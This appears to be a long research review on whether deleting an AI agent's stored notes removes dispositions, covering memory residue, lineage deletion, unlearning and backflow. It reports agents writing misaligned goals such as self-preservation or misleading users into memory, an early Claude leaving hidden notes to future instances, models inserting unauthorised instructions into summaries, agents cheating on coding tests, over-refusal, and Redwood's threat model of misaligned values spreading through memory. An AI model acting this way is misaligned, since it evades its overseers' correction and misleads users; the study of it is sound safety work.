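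Deletion can also improve an agent. Agent 7 had wrongly noted that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that throwing worked better. After the researchers erased this, the agent built significantly taller columns. The third deletion had mixed effects. Agent 1 had discovered that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it in mid-jump, which the designers had not known. Without that note, it took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire instead of 60 seconds. But it got more objects onto the Spire in the other test, apparently because it went back to placing them, which is slower but more reliable.

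Cloos and colleagues selected these three agents, and the five runs repeat a test on one set of notes instead of covering five different histories. It is unknown how often deleting the notes would remove the behaviour this cleanly in an agent picked at random.

The researchers did not try removing the notes of Agent 12, which might have benefited most. Its notes contained a "verified" claim that jumping was useless for climbing, and advice not to waste time on it. In thirty hours, the agent never got onto any of the raised platforms, although other agents regularly jumped onto them. Experience is unlikely to correct a note like this, because an agent that follows it never collects the evidence against it.

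### Partial deletions

Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of each technique, and deleting only some of them might have done much less. When Dabas and colleagues mixed trait notes with neutral ones in different proportions, even a small share of trait notes could produce nearly the full drift. A user who deletes four of five notes about their impatience may therefore see little change in the agent's behaviour.

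The number of notes mattered more in Zhao and colleagues' study. In the household tests, agents that loaded seven or nine past experiences for each task were consistently less safe than agents that loaded one or three. The studies may differ because one clear statement of a preference is enough to act on, whereas each record of a finished task only nudges the agent towards finishing the next.

Memory software can also make the offending note harder to find. Dabas and colleagues passed the users' habits through three systems (Mem0, MemPalace and SimpleMem) that select what to store from a conversation. These systems often dropped the private context and stored the preference as a general directive. A user searching for a remark about novels may not recognise the stored version.

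Deleting everything also has a drawback, because notes can make an agent more cautious. Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to the agents' experience and controlled whether the resulting notes recorded refusals, completed tasks or both. With GPT-4o, records of refusals largely prevented the rise in attack success, even when the notes also included records of completed harmful tasks. But the refusal records also made the agent fail more harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too often. Deleting all of these notes would remove both the caution and the excess refusals.

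### Leanings that the notes did not carry

Some leanings do not pass through notes. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) tested whether a judge's bias could reach a later agent through stored notes. One agent wrote four answers to each of 20 questions, and a judge that favoured either long answers or appeals to authority picked one to store as a note. A second agent then answered questions using either these notes or notes chosen by a neutral judge. Liu measured the distance between the two sets of scores, where zero means the choice of notes made no difference.

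The preference for length passed through on DeepSeek V4-Chat, with a distance of 13.18 (95% confidence interval 9.05 to 21.10). The distance fell to 2.03 when a model summarised the notes before storing them, perhaps because summaries shorten everything. The bias towards authority did not pass through in any of 15 controlled runs. The distance of 11.45 reported for it in Liu's abstract comes from a single run that later runs did not reproduce. The preference for length had no effect on DeepSeek V4-Pro, or on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a single exploratory run.

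This is weak evidence. The stored answers hardly differed in length to begin with, averaging 298 words under the biased judge and 290 under the neutral one. For authority, the biased judge roughly doubled the density of authoritative phrases according to one appendix, but according to another, all the candidate answers scored about the same regardless of such phrases. The notes in those runs may have contained too little bias to pass on. Liu suggests that newer models resist this kind of influence, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, also a 2026 model, had a drift of 0.74 in Dabas and colleagues' study, near the top of the range they found.

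On the island, leaving out the agents' self-description file had no clear effect either. The file described them as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring, which is as close to a stated value as anything in these experiments. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents on Claude Opus 4.7 without the file and with a much shorter standing prompt, and after thirty hours saw no clear difference in the range of activities these agents had taken up.

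The curiosity apparently came from the weights or from parts of the setup that stayed the same, such as an automatic message telling the agent to continue doing whatever it wanted. The comparison was coarse because it recorded only which activities each agent took up. It also didn't test deletion, since these agents had never had the file. Agents running on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 had the file but took up far fewer activities. This also suggests that the curiosity came from the model, although those agents ran in different software. Experiments that swap notes between models are a better test.

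### What a comparison at one moment misses

The effect of removing an agent's notes can depend on when the experimenter removes them. Shao and colleagues followed a customer-service agent on Qwen2.5-72B through 100 rounds with simulated users and tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then adopted the rule that refunds lead to good ratings. Removing its notes at round 50 would probably have made little difference, but removing them at round 70 could have made a large one.

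Zhao and colleagues also tracked their agents over time. Attack success rose early and stayed above its initial level for every model. In the longest run, Qwen3-32B went from about 52% to just over 55% in more than 800 steps, a small rise on 657 test cases that could be partly due to chance. Later experience did not undo the effect of the notes, but the notes stayed in place throughout, so we don't know from these runs what the agents would have done if a developer had deleted the notes partway through.

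The island deletions are the closest thing to such a test, but they ended after an hour. Two of the 13 new agents built more than two towers, which takes extra cubes, so at least 15% discovered the rock's effect in that hour. One of the two had declared its job finished at two towers. It then noticed an unexplained new cube near the rock, threw the rock to see whether more would appear, and went on to build five towers.

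Suppose the edited Agent 2 had the same 15% chance of rediscovering the technique in every hour. It would then fail to do so in all five of its one-hour runs about 43% of the time, so their result is no evidence that the technique was gone for good. Under the two-state model, and given that the island agents rarely deleted what they had written, the technique would probably be back in the notes within five hours and almost certainly within thirty, which would count as relearning. The deletion left the agent four towers short in the first hour, but it might make no difference by the second day.

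The technique is also a skill rather than a value. The researchers gave the agent the goal of building towers in their message, and the edited agent still built as many towers as twelve cubes allow. It had lost only a means to that goal, and the experiment did not test whether deleting notes could remove a goal. The refund cases and the impatient users come closer to values, because there the notes changed which outcomes the agent favoured. In the with-and-without comparisons, however, the researchers supplied the histories and habits, and each trial ended with the agent's answer or tool call, so the agents without notes had no later sessions in which they could have written a new reason to hurry.

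## Where can a disposition survive a deletion?

When Cloos and colleagues deleted a technique from an island agent's notes, they knew that the agent kept two memory files, and they erased every mention from both. Most people who delete a note don't know everywhere its content is stored, because the model keeps writing new notes from old ones. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, keep notes on five long conversations. After each session, the model read the three most similar earlier notes and wrote a summary and up to eight facts. It produced 967 derived notes from 2,795 turns of conversation, about one for every three turns.

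The researchers had planted 35 secrets in these conversations, such as the door code of a new apartment. The model copied 14 of them exactly into derived notes and at least mentioned the topic of 22. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, copied 60 of 71 secrets exactly, so models that take better notes may leave more copies.

The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) divides what remains after a deletion into content that is still readable, influence on the agent's decisions, and material from which someone could reconstruct the content. Deleting the original record removes only readable content, and only from one place. To protect a secret, a developer has to consider everything a thief could read, whereas changing an agent's behaviour only requires considering what the agent will read again, including text that never mentions the deleted line. Most of the measurements below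 concern secrets, because it is easy to check whether an agent has reproduced a code.

### Summaries and neighbouring notes

If the model summarizes a record before the user deletes it, the summary keeps a copy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured how often such copies remain usable. They inserted random codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" into users' past chats and deleted them. To get the codes back, they asked the agent directly, asked what it remembered about the user, and issued a fake debugging command. Their residue score is the share of codes the agent reproduced exactly, calculated separately for the original records and the summaries.

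When the software stored key facts from each chat, deleting only the original text left a score of 0.21 in the summaries with Gemma 3 12B and 0.22 with GPT-4o-mini. Gemma's score was also 0.21 with no deletion, so deleting the original text had no measurable effect on the copy in its summaries. The score fell to zero if the software also rewrote the summaries from the cleaned text, deleted the copied code from them, or replaced the code with a redaction mark.

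These scores come from only 50 chat histories, and they may understate the problem for dispositions. Most of the codes were missing from the summaries because the model had never included them. A model is likely to drop a random code when it condenses a chat, but it would probably keep the fact that a user wants quick answers. Chen and colleagues also point out that a search for exact strings cannot detect a paraphrase.

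In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) ruled out guessing by running each test both with an agent that had seen a secret before they deleted the record and with one that had never seen it. A single question recovered about two thirds of the secrets from the exposed agents, which ran on Qwen2.5-7B, and none from the others. This is unsurprising because the summaries in this test repeated the original notes word for word. In a more informative variant, no complete copy of the secret survived, but its three parts remained in separate notes and the rule for combining them was public. Models from three families rebuilt the secret in 62% to 99% of cases.

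They also found that some apparent successes at forgetting were scoring errors. The model had given the correct secret, but in a part of its reply that the scoring program didn't read. A reported leak rate of zero is therefore worth checking against the raw replies.

Sometimes the remaining notes contain no part of the deleted fact but still imply it. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into fifteen long conversations, along with a trail of ordinary remarks for each secret. For example, a contract might name a firm, a filing might name the firm's owner, and a remark about a dinner might name the owner's spouse. No single remark reveals the secret, but several combinations do.

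The researchers deleted each message that stated a secret, along with everything the software had derived from it. A model given all the surviving notes from the trail still worked out 85% to 99% of the secrets. It recovered fewer when it had to find the notes through the memory system's own search, and only 17% to 29% with a system that retrieves whole sessions. A user who tested the deletion by asking the agent would therefore often conclude that the secret was gone, although a differently worded question might find the rest of the trail.

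The main difficulty was finding the right notes to delete. Removing three well-chosen turns breaks the average trail, and five are always enough. But when a model chose ten more turns to delete from twenty search results, 39% to 76% of the secrets remained recoverable. Widening the search while keeping the number of deletions fixed helped more than deleting everything the original search had found.

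A value could survive in the same way, for example in the thirty lessons about shortcuts described earlier. But Zhang and colleagues designed every trail to be sufficient, so their result shows only that such residue can occur, not how often it occurs in ordinary notes.

### Restoring a self-description but keeping the memory

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested something closer to a value. An agent running on GPT-4.1 mini had a self-description with instructions to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description of a concise, decisive and action-oriented agent, and let the agent build up memory from five repeated prompts in which users asked for speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memory.

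The agent answered five questions about risky decisions, such as whether to release a security patch with incomplete data or approve a contract with a vague clause. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored each answer from 1 to 7. The trait score in the table measures how strongly the answers reflected the edited description.

| Condition | Trait | Action bias | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Match with current description |
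|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the trait score from 2.0 to 7.0, a shift of 5.0 points. After the restoration the score was 5.4, still 3.4 points above the baseline. Dividing what remained by the whole shift gives

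$$\hat{H} = \frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = \frac{3.4}{5.0} = 0.68.$$

Restoring the file left 68% of the shift in place. Tallam calls this fraction the hysteresis ratio (hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its history). The ratio would be 0 if restoring the file undid the whole shift and 1 if it undid none of it.

The exact figure of 68% deserves little weight. The same calculation gives 65% for action bias and 94% for thoroughness, so the result depends on the choice of score. The trait score had also reached the top of the scale, and if the edit's full effect was larger than the scale could measure, 68% overstates how much of it remained. The experiment has one author, one small model, five tasks and an AI judge that could see the agent's current description, and Tallam describes the result as preliminary.

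The memory-building prompts make the result harder to interpret. One of them asked the agent to remember that "speed and momentum matter more than completeness in the first response". The agent would probably have stored and acted on this under its original description too, but Tallam did not run that comparison. The edited description may therefore have contributed little or nothing to what the memory preserved. If so, the agent was following its users' recorded wishes, which remained in memory after the self-description was restored.

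Tallam also did not test an agent with its description restored and its memory wiped. That agent would have the same weights and text as the one in the first row, so it should score about 2.0 at first. Running it for more sessions could have shown whether the trait returns by itself. The experiment provides no evidence about that, because the old memory was there throughout. It does show that a developer who corrects the most visible file can leave most of the behaviour in place.

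### Sessions that are already running

Deleting a stored note doesn't remove its text from the context of a session that has already loaded it. The agent may also have planned its next steps around the note. If the conversation has become too long, the software may have had the model condense older turns into a compaction summary, which can paraphrase the note. The model also caches intermediate calculations to avoid reprocessing the same text at every step, and the cached calculations for any text after the note depend on the note.

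Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, gave an agent running on Llama 3.1 8B a fact such as a home address and let it work with the fact for several turns. They then deleted the stored record mid-session and set the agent another task. In three sets of tests, the agent revealed or used the fact in 86%, 100% and 97% of sessions when they left the record in place, and the rates were exactly the same when they deleted it.

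Telling the agent to forget the fact seemed to work better, with rates of 38%, 72% and 0%. But when the researchers asked the agent six different questions, including what it was supposed to forget, it always revealed the fact in response to at least one of them.

In another of their tests, the agent had to choose between two nearly equivalent providers after the user had ruled one out and then withdrawn the objection. An agent that had never seen the objection avoided that provider 32% of the time. After the researchers deleted the stored preference, the agent avoided the provider every time. When they also removed the original text from the session but kept the agent's own summary and plan, it still did so 80% of the time. The agent's replies never mentioned the deleted preference in either case, so a developer could not have detected it by searching them.

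A note can still influence an agent after its text is cut from the cache, because the agent computed the rest of the cache while the note was present. When Yao and colleagues cut only the text, the agent still leaked the fact it contained in up to 93% of sessions. They instead returned the session to the point just before the fact arrived and reran everything after it without the fact. The resulting agent matched one that had never seen the fact on all of their tests. If a note enters at turn $\tau$ of a session with $T$ turns, this method requires rerunning $T-\tau+1$ turns, or 11 turns for a note that arrived at turn 30 of 40.

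This method assumes that the user's later messages would have been the same without the fact, and that the software can restore files and tools to their earlier state. Most users will find it easier to start a new session, but that helps only if the old session has not already written the preference into a summary or note that the new session will load.

### Indexes, histories and backups

Some copies remain in storage although the agent can no longer find them. Many memory systems search by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The common search indexes link each embedding to its neighbours, and removing one would disrupt these links, so the software often only marks it as deleted. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 records from a ChromaDB database through its normal interface and recovered all 500 embeddings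 from the index file. A type of index in FAISS, another popular search tool, has no delete function. The researchers could not read the file format of a third system, Weaviate, but inferred that the embeddings remained because the database grew after the deletion.

Embeddings can also reveal the text behind them. The researchers reconstructed 25.5% of people's names and 46.4% of places from the deleted embeddings of 98 biographies. This matters a great deal for privacy but much less for an agent's behaviour. ChromaDB's search did not return the deleted records, so an agent using it would not have read them. Many history tables and backups also go unread by the agent, but they can affect it later if someone restores an old copy or the software uses one to rebuild the memory.

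Deleting a memory can create a new copy of it. Ameur and colleagues found that the memory system mem0 writes the text of a deleted memory into a history table. In a small test, they searched mem0 for memories about three planted secrets and deleted every match. None of the remaining memories mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in the database files.

Users of commercial products must rely on what the company tells them about such copies. OpenAI advises ChatGPT users who want to remove something from memory to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned it, since deleting one leaves the other unchanged. The information may also be in the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files or connected apps, and users must remove it from each. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. According to its *Chat and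 file retention in ChatGPT*, the company erases deleted chats within 30 days unless it has already separated them from the user's identity or must keep them for security or legal reasons.

Copies can also exist outside the agent's own store. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists audit records and memory shared between agents among the places where material derived from a memory may remain. If two agents share a store and only one owner deletes the line about speed, the other agent may hold a copy and write it back.

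### Deletion by lineage

Software can find derived notes reliably only if it records where they came from. Suppose the company's agent has the six items below, and the manager wants to withdraw item A.

| Item | Content | Written from |
|---|---|---|
| A | Manager's message: "Speed matters more than checking." | |
| B | Test log: the full suite took forty minutes | |
| C | Weekly summary: "The team wants speed. The full suite takes forty minutes." | A, B |
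| D | Log from the accounting software: columns added once, bank statement not opened, no errors reported | |
| E | Lesson: "Reconcile invoices in one pass, because the team wants speed." | C, D |
| F | Tip: "Use the short test command for small changes." | B |

The software starts at A and follows the links forward. C came from A, and E came from C, so the software must withdraw both along with A. B, D and F can stay. It then rewrites C from its remaining sources as "The full suite takes forty minutes." It must do this before rewriting E, because otherwise the model would read the old summary and copy the preference back. If too little remains to support a note, the software leaves it out.

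*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order. It withdraws all affected items before repairing any, rebuilds what it can, and returns an item to use only after it passes a check. The paper compares it with six existing memory systems, including mem0, which do not follow links in this way. After a deletion, correction or change of tool, those systems left 70% to 94% of the affected items in use. *MEMOREPAIR* left none, but this follows from its design, because the experiment supplied a complete record of the links. After deletions, it restored only 22% of the items it could try to repair in one benchmark and 5% in the other.

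An agent may also have acted on a note before it was deleted. *MemTX* (2026) reverses the actions it can and records the rest as irreversible. If a deleted note had led an agent to issue a refund, for example, the software would record the payment as irreversible. It cannot repair anything that has no record of what it was derived from.

The hardest part is deciding what counts as a source. Ameur and colleagues compared a strict rule, which counts everything in the model's context when it wrote the note, with a looser rule, which counts only the three items most similar to the note. They asked the software to forget the 35 planted secrets, then searched everything an intruder could read. Without any links, 22 secrets or their topics could still be recovered from derived notes. The looser rule reduced this to 3 and the strict rule to none, but the strict rule erased 526 items and the looser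 rule only 56. In the example above, the strict rule would also erase the harmless tip F if A happened to be in the context when the model wrote it.

The number of sources largely determines how many notes the strict rule erases. Suppose that users delete a random share $p$ of all messages. A note that drew on $f$ messages survives only if none of them is among the deleted ones, which has probability

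$$(1-p)^f.$$

If users delete 1% of messages, a note that drew on 4 messages survives 96% of the time, and one that drew on 180 survives 16% of the time. Notes written from whole sessions can easily draw on 180 messages, because the model also reads older summaries, each with its own sources. With Qwen2.5-7B, deleting 1% of messages erased 73% of the derived notes when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it wrote notes from four turns at a time. In both cases, the agent's ability to answer questions was restored when the model rewrote the lost notes from the surviving messages.

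For backups, Ameur and colleagues encrypt each note with a key that depends on the keys of its sources. Destroying the key to A then makes C and E, which derive from A, unreadable even in copies that the software cannot reach.

The strict rule comes with a proof that everything outside the erased notes is independent of the deleted message. The proof assumes that the original inputs, such as messages and tool results, are independent of one another. That assumption may be reasonable for a door code but often fails for a disposition. Item D in the example is a log from the accounting software, so the rule treats it as an original input with no sources. Yet the log shows a hurried job because the agent had read A. When the model rewrites E from D, it may conclude that one pass is enough for invoices, which would restore the preference for speed. Preventing this would also require linking each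 action to the notes the agent had read before taking it.

Users of current products generally cannot check any of these links. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that public documentation for deployed assistants describes how to view and delete memories but gives less information about where derived memories came from or how far a deletion reaches.

### Notes that have already trained a model

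Deleting a note does not change the weights of a model already trained on it, so a disposition the model learned from the note can survive. The same applies to transcripts of the agent's work, which can teach a model to hurry even if none of them mentions speed.

A user's settings determine whether OpenAI may train on notes from a personal ChatGPT account. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from its business and education products or on data developers send through its API. Existing chats remain after a user opts out of training, and deleting one does not undo any training that has already used it. A single user's notes would be a tiny part of a model's training data and would probably have little effect on its general dispositions.

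The effect could be much larger when a developer trains a small model, or an add-on to a larger one, on a single agent's logs. *MEMOREPAIR* treats skills learned this way as descendants of the notes behind them. When someone deletes a source, the system divides the training examples into those to forget and those to keep, adjusts the weights accordingly, and tests the result before using it. These adjustments are hard to verify and can fail. Yao and colleagues note that removing the influence of training data exactly requires retraining from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. For the developer of a small agent, this could simply mean going back to the version from before the notes entered the training data.

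Training a model on an agent's notes can also move part of a value from the notes into the weights. In the invented example with a weak tendency, the company's agent skipped 60 checks per 100 tasks with its notes and 12 without them. Suppose the developer trains the model on a year of the agent's lessons, and the new model skips 40 with an empty store. Some of the preference for speed that used to depend on the notes is now part of the model's prior. Wiping the notes would still lower the rate from 60 to 40, but the agent would start its next set of notes with a much stronger preference for speed than it had a year earlier.

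## Does a disposition outside the notes write itself back into them?

If a developer deletes every copy of a note and the agent still shows the disposition it described, without having relearned it from users or tasks, the disposition must have come from the weights or the fixed text in the agent's prompt.

To test this directly, experimenters would take a model that acquired a disposition in training, wipe its notes, and change nothing else. They would then run it for many sessions and check whether the disposition appears in the new notes. They would also give the same tasks to a model without the disposition, because a note that both models write probably comes from the tasks. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment on a trained value. Researchers have tested parts of the process with facts, with values given in a prompt, and with agents that start with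 empty notes and no task.

### Backflow

*Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the return of deleted content "backflow", which can run in either direction between weights and memory. If a developer removes a fact from the weights but not from memory, the software keeps putting it back in front of the model. If the developer deletes the fact from memory but not from the weights, the agent can produce it in a later conversation and store it again. This second case is what regeneration would look like for a fact.

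Under their definition, an agent has forgotten something only if it does not reveal it, keeps nothing derived from it in memory, cannot write it back, and still performs well on everything else. Deleting notes could satisfy the memory condition without preventing the agent from writing the deleted content back.

To meet all four conditions, Wang and colleagues clean the memory first and then adjust the weights. The adjustment minimises

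$$L = L_{\text{keep}} + \lambda T^2 D_{\text{forget}}.$$

The first term trains the model to answer the questions whose answers it should retain. The second measures how far its answers to the other questions are from those of an untrained, randomly initialised model. This comparison is meant to make the model uncertain, because penalising correct answers tends to make it confidently wrong. $\lambda$ sets the weight given to forgetting, and $T$ smooths the probabilities being compared. The method cleans the memory before training so that the memory cannot feed the deleted content back in.

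The test used II-Medical-8B, a small medical model with a memory of 2,000 entries. The software retrieved five entries for each question. The table gives results for 100 medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset that the agent was supposed to forget.

| What the researchers changed | Accuracy on questions to forget | Accuracy on other test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.33% | 91.00% |
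| Memory only | 85.67% | 88.33% |
| Weights only | 74.33% | 91.00% |
| Memory and weights | 73.00% | 92.50% |

Deleting from memory made little difference to accuracy, while changing the weights lowered it by 15 percentage points. The weights may have kept the deleted content, but medical knowledge from the model's original training could also explain much of this result. The model answers 78.39% of MedQA questions correctly with no memory, and an agent that had never stored these 100 questions might score about the same. Leftover records or slightly easier questions could explain the remaining gap of about seven points. Accuracy after both changes was 73.00%, below the model's score without a memory, so changing the weights may have suppressed general medical knowledge as well as the deleted records.

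Another of their comparisons suggests that deleting entries leaves traces of them in the memory. On MedMCQA, a second set of exam questions, they kept the weights fixed and tried different ways of cleaning the memory. Deleting only the target entries left accuracy on the questions to be forgotten at 88.33%. Rebuilding the search index as well lowered it to 82.67%, and rebuilding the whole memory from the material to be kept lowered it to 72.00%. Because the weights stayed fixed, the 16-point drop came from removing what deletion had left in the memory. Changing the weights too lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 71.33%.

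These figures are hard to interpret precisely. The 72.00% is surprisingly low, since the model scores 84.71% on MedMCQA without a memory. Entries that the software retrieved about other questions may have misled it. The paper also gives identical results for its full method in two tables, one labelled as forgetting 100 questions and the other 1,000, so it is unclear which case the comparison describes.

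Neither comparison shows the agent writing anything back. The closest experiment is a short loop in which the agent stored two medical questions with their answers, used them, deleted one, and then got the deleted question again. The software always found that record before the deletion and never afterwards, while the other record remained available. This measures retrieval, but doesn't show whether the agent answered the question from its weights and saved the answer as a new note. Wang and colleagues mention a case study in which cleaning only one side allowed backflow, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

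It is still plausible that the weights write deleted facts back into the notes. A model that knows a drug's side effects can mention them when a patient asks, and may then note that it did so. How often this happens after a deletion is unknown. Values may behave differently, because users don't usually ask an agent about its preference for speed.

### Values supplied by a prompt

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether an agent writes down a value that it holds outside its notes. Each run had two sessions. In the first, a system prompt gave the agent a harmful or unwanted value in a setting where it could not act on that value. In the second, an agent with a neutral prompt got an unrelated task in a setting where it could. Only the memory carried over between sessions. A run counted as a success if the first agent wrote the value down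 and the second agent acted on it in simulation.

The study covered 11 models and 20 scenarios, with goals ranging from self-preservation to misleading a user. The combined rates leave out Claude Fable 5 because its provider's safety filters blocked most of the scenarios. When the prompt described only what the agent cared about and how it behaved, without telling it to pursue a goal or write anything down, 18% of runs succeeded, ranging from 4% for Mistral Medium to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the prompt stated the goal explicitly, the combined rate was 58%.

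No run succeeded when the first session also used a neutral prompt. The tasks, tools and memory were the same, so if the tasks had taught the goal, some of the neutral agents should have picked it up too. This rules out relearning, so the goal in the notes came from the prompt, which wiping the notes would not have changed. Each of the eight repetitions for a model and scenario started afresh, so the repetitions resemble the same agent after repeated wipes. An agent that keeps such a prompt would presumably write the goal again at a similar rate.

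The neutral runs also suggest that the weights produced by ordinary training rarely, if ever, lead these models to write down and carry out these particular goals in these settings. They provide little evidence about milder tendencies, such as a preference for speed.

A prompt is an imperfect stand-in for the weights, and the differences could bias the result in either direction. The prompt was present only in the first session, but a trained value would also be present when the second agent read the note. That agent would then be more inclined to act on the note, and might act even without one, so 18% could be too low.

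But a prompt also puts the value into words in front of the model, which makes it easy to copy or paraphrase. An agent trained to hurry might do so for a year without ever writing that speed comes first. Das and colleagues also used the most effective prompt they could find for each model and scenario, and they set up the first session so that the agent had a reason to leave a message. Training does neither. Das and colleagues present the rates as evidence that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is, and they state that they have not shown that misalignment from training behaves the same way.

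Das and colleagues also cite a few company reports that may be closer to the trained case. An early version of Claude left hidden notes to future instances of itself, and OpenAI models wrote unauthorised instructions into their own compaction summaries. These reports suggest that models can put such content into their notes outside this experiment. But as Das and colleagues describe these cases, nobody wiped the notes to see whether the behaviour returned.

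### How long an unwanted note lasts

Once an agent has written such a note, waiting is a poor substitute for deleting it. Das and colleagues tested ten model-scenario pairs, with up to 100 unrelated sessions between the writing of the note and the test. These sessions added a lot of material to the memory in eight pairs, and in five of those the agent still carried out the goal at close to the highest possible rate after 100 sessions. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 did so nearly every time in one scenario each, although about 58 kilobytes of other notes had accumulated.

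In the other three pairs, which had the most harmful goals in this experiment, the effect faded. A later session of Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded a warning that the note was malicious, and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged its note as suspicious in the next session. GPT-5 Mini never explicitly rejected the goal but acted on it less often as other notes accumulated. So an agent's later notes can sometimes have the same effect as deleting the original note.

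The intervening sessions could add notes but not delete them, so the experiment could not measure how often agents lose such notes in ordinary use, which is the chance $b$ in the two-state model. It measured only whether a note keeps working while it stays in the store.

Notes can also affect a model that did not write them. In 12 combinations of models and scenarios, an agent carried out the goal more often after reading another model's note than after reading its own. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 8 runs with its own notes and in 5 of 8 with notes from GPT-5 Mini. In another, it did so in 2 of 8 runs with its own notes and in all 8 with notes from Gemini 3.6 Flash. With so few runs, the first difference could easily be due to chance, but the second is less likely to be.

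In most of these combinations, the second model acted almost every time the researchers placed the note directly in its memory. It had scored low on its own mainly because it seldom wrote the note. A developer who replaces the model but keeps the notes may therefore keep a goal that the new model would rarely have written. Disabling the memory tool reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

### When the weights rarely produce the value

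If a model rarely writes a certain kind of note but usually acts on one when it reads it, deletion could work very well. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) describes how such a value might take hold. In its example, an AI occasionally notices that it dislikes how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. Usually it does something minor about this and stops there. Once in a while, however, it writes a prominent note asking future instances to take the issue further. Some instances that read the note write similar ones, and eventually the whole deployment shares a value that the original model almost never expressed.

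Redwood argues that the values that spread might be the dangerous ones, because an agent that wants long-term influence has a motive to pass this aim on, which an agent that merely likes short answers lacks. Tests before release could miss such a value because the model seldom shows it until the notes have built up.

On this account, the memory does most of the work, and a wipe returns the agent to a state in which the value is rare. The two-state model shows how much this helps. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a session without the note writes it, and suppose that the note then stays until the next wipe. If the developer wipes the memory every $n$ sessions, the average share of sessions that start with the note is

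$$1-\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{n\varepsilon}.$$

| Chance of writing the note in a session | Wipe every 100 sessions | Wipe every 1,000 | Wipe every 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 37% | 90% |
| 1 in 5 | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |

In all three rows, nearly every session would eventually start with the note if there were no wipes. Wiping every 100 sessions almost eliminates a note that the weights produce once in 100,000 sessions, but has little effect on one they produce once in five.

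The table also shows that what counts as "rare" depends on the scale of the deployment. If thousands of sessions a day share a memory, a note with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being written in each session appears several times a day, and a weekly wipe would achieve little. Redwood suggests using several independent memories as well as deleting them periodically. Splitting 1,000 sessions evenly among ten memories gives each one 100 sessions between wipes, which lowers the share in the middle row from 37% to 5%.

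Redwood also proposes running some instances without memory and using a copy of the model that cannot read the memory to monitor the others. Asking an agent whether its own notes look suspicious is less reliable, because an agent that has come to endorse a value may choose not to report it. The monitoring copy would not have read the notes, but it might lack the context needed to recognise a bad action.

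To remove a value, deletion has to cover everything through which it spreads. Redwood Research counts shared code, workplace chats and regular retraining on recent work as forms of long-term memory.

When Redwood published this argument, it called the risk speculative and knew of no clear examples. Later results from Das and colleagues support part of the argument. Their models never completed the harmful sequence when given neutral prompts, but they often acted on a goal they found in memory. However, the researchers' prompts had put those goals there. Nobody has shown that a rare lapse by an ordinary model can spread through a memory in this way, or measured $\varepsilon$ for a trained value.

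### When separate agents write the same notes

A developer can measure $\varepsilon$ without deleting anything, because a completely wiped agent is the same system as a new one. Several new agents with the same weights can therefore stand in for one agent wiped several times. If they all write similar notes, a wiped agent would probably write similar notes again. But it is hard to tell whether the similarity comes from the weights or from something else the agents share.

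The island agents independently discovered the same technique. This is a case of relearning, because they learned the technique from the world around them. Their false beliefs, which did not come from that world, varied from agent to agent.

A user's passing remark can prompt the same note just as reliably. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), five models chatted with a user about everyday matters, such as organising a garage or planning a dinner menu, and then wrote notes. When the chats included the remark, between 78% and 100% of the notes mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms, depending on the model, compared with 0% to 5% when the same chats left it out. The models' strong shared tendency to turn a remark into a lasting trait almost never produced the trait without the remark.

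If a user deletes such a note, it will almost certainly come back if they make the remark again, but probably not otherwise. The remark affected behaviour much less than it affected the notes. Compared with the same chat without the remark, the notes clearly made only DeepSeek more likely to omit important information later. Gemini already omitted more after an earlier chat without any remark (27%) than after no chat (16%).

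Ordinary tasks can teach an agent bad habits as well. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents formed their own memories from harmless work, and a procedure they had learned for repairing software tests led them to cheat on later coding tasks. An agent that returned to the same repair work after its notes were wiped could learn the procedure and misuse it again. The misuse would come partly from the model's tendency to overgeneralise, but the agent would first have to relearn the procedure from the repair work.

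### Agents with no task

Removing the task makes it easier to see what the model itself contributes. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each. The agents started with an empty memory and were told in the prompt that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent ended each cycle by writing a private note to itself for the next one.

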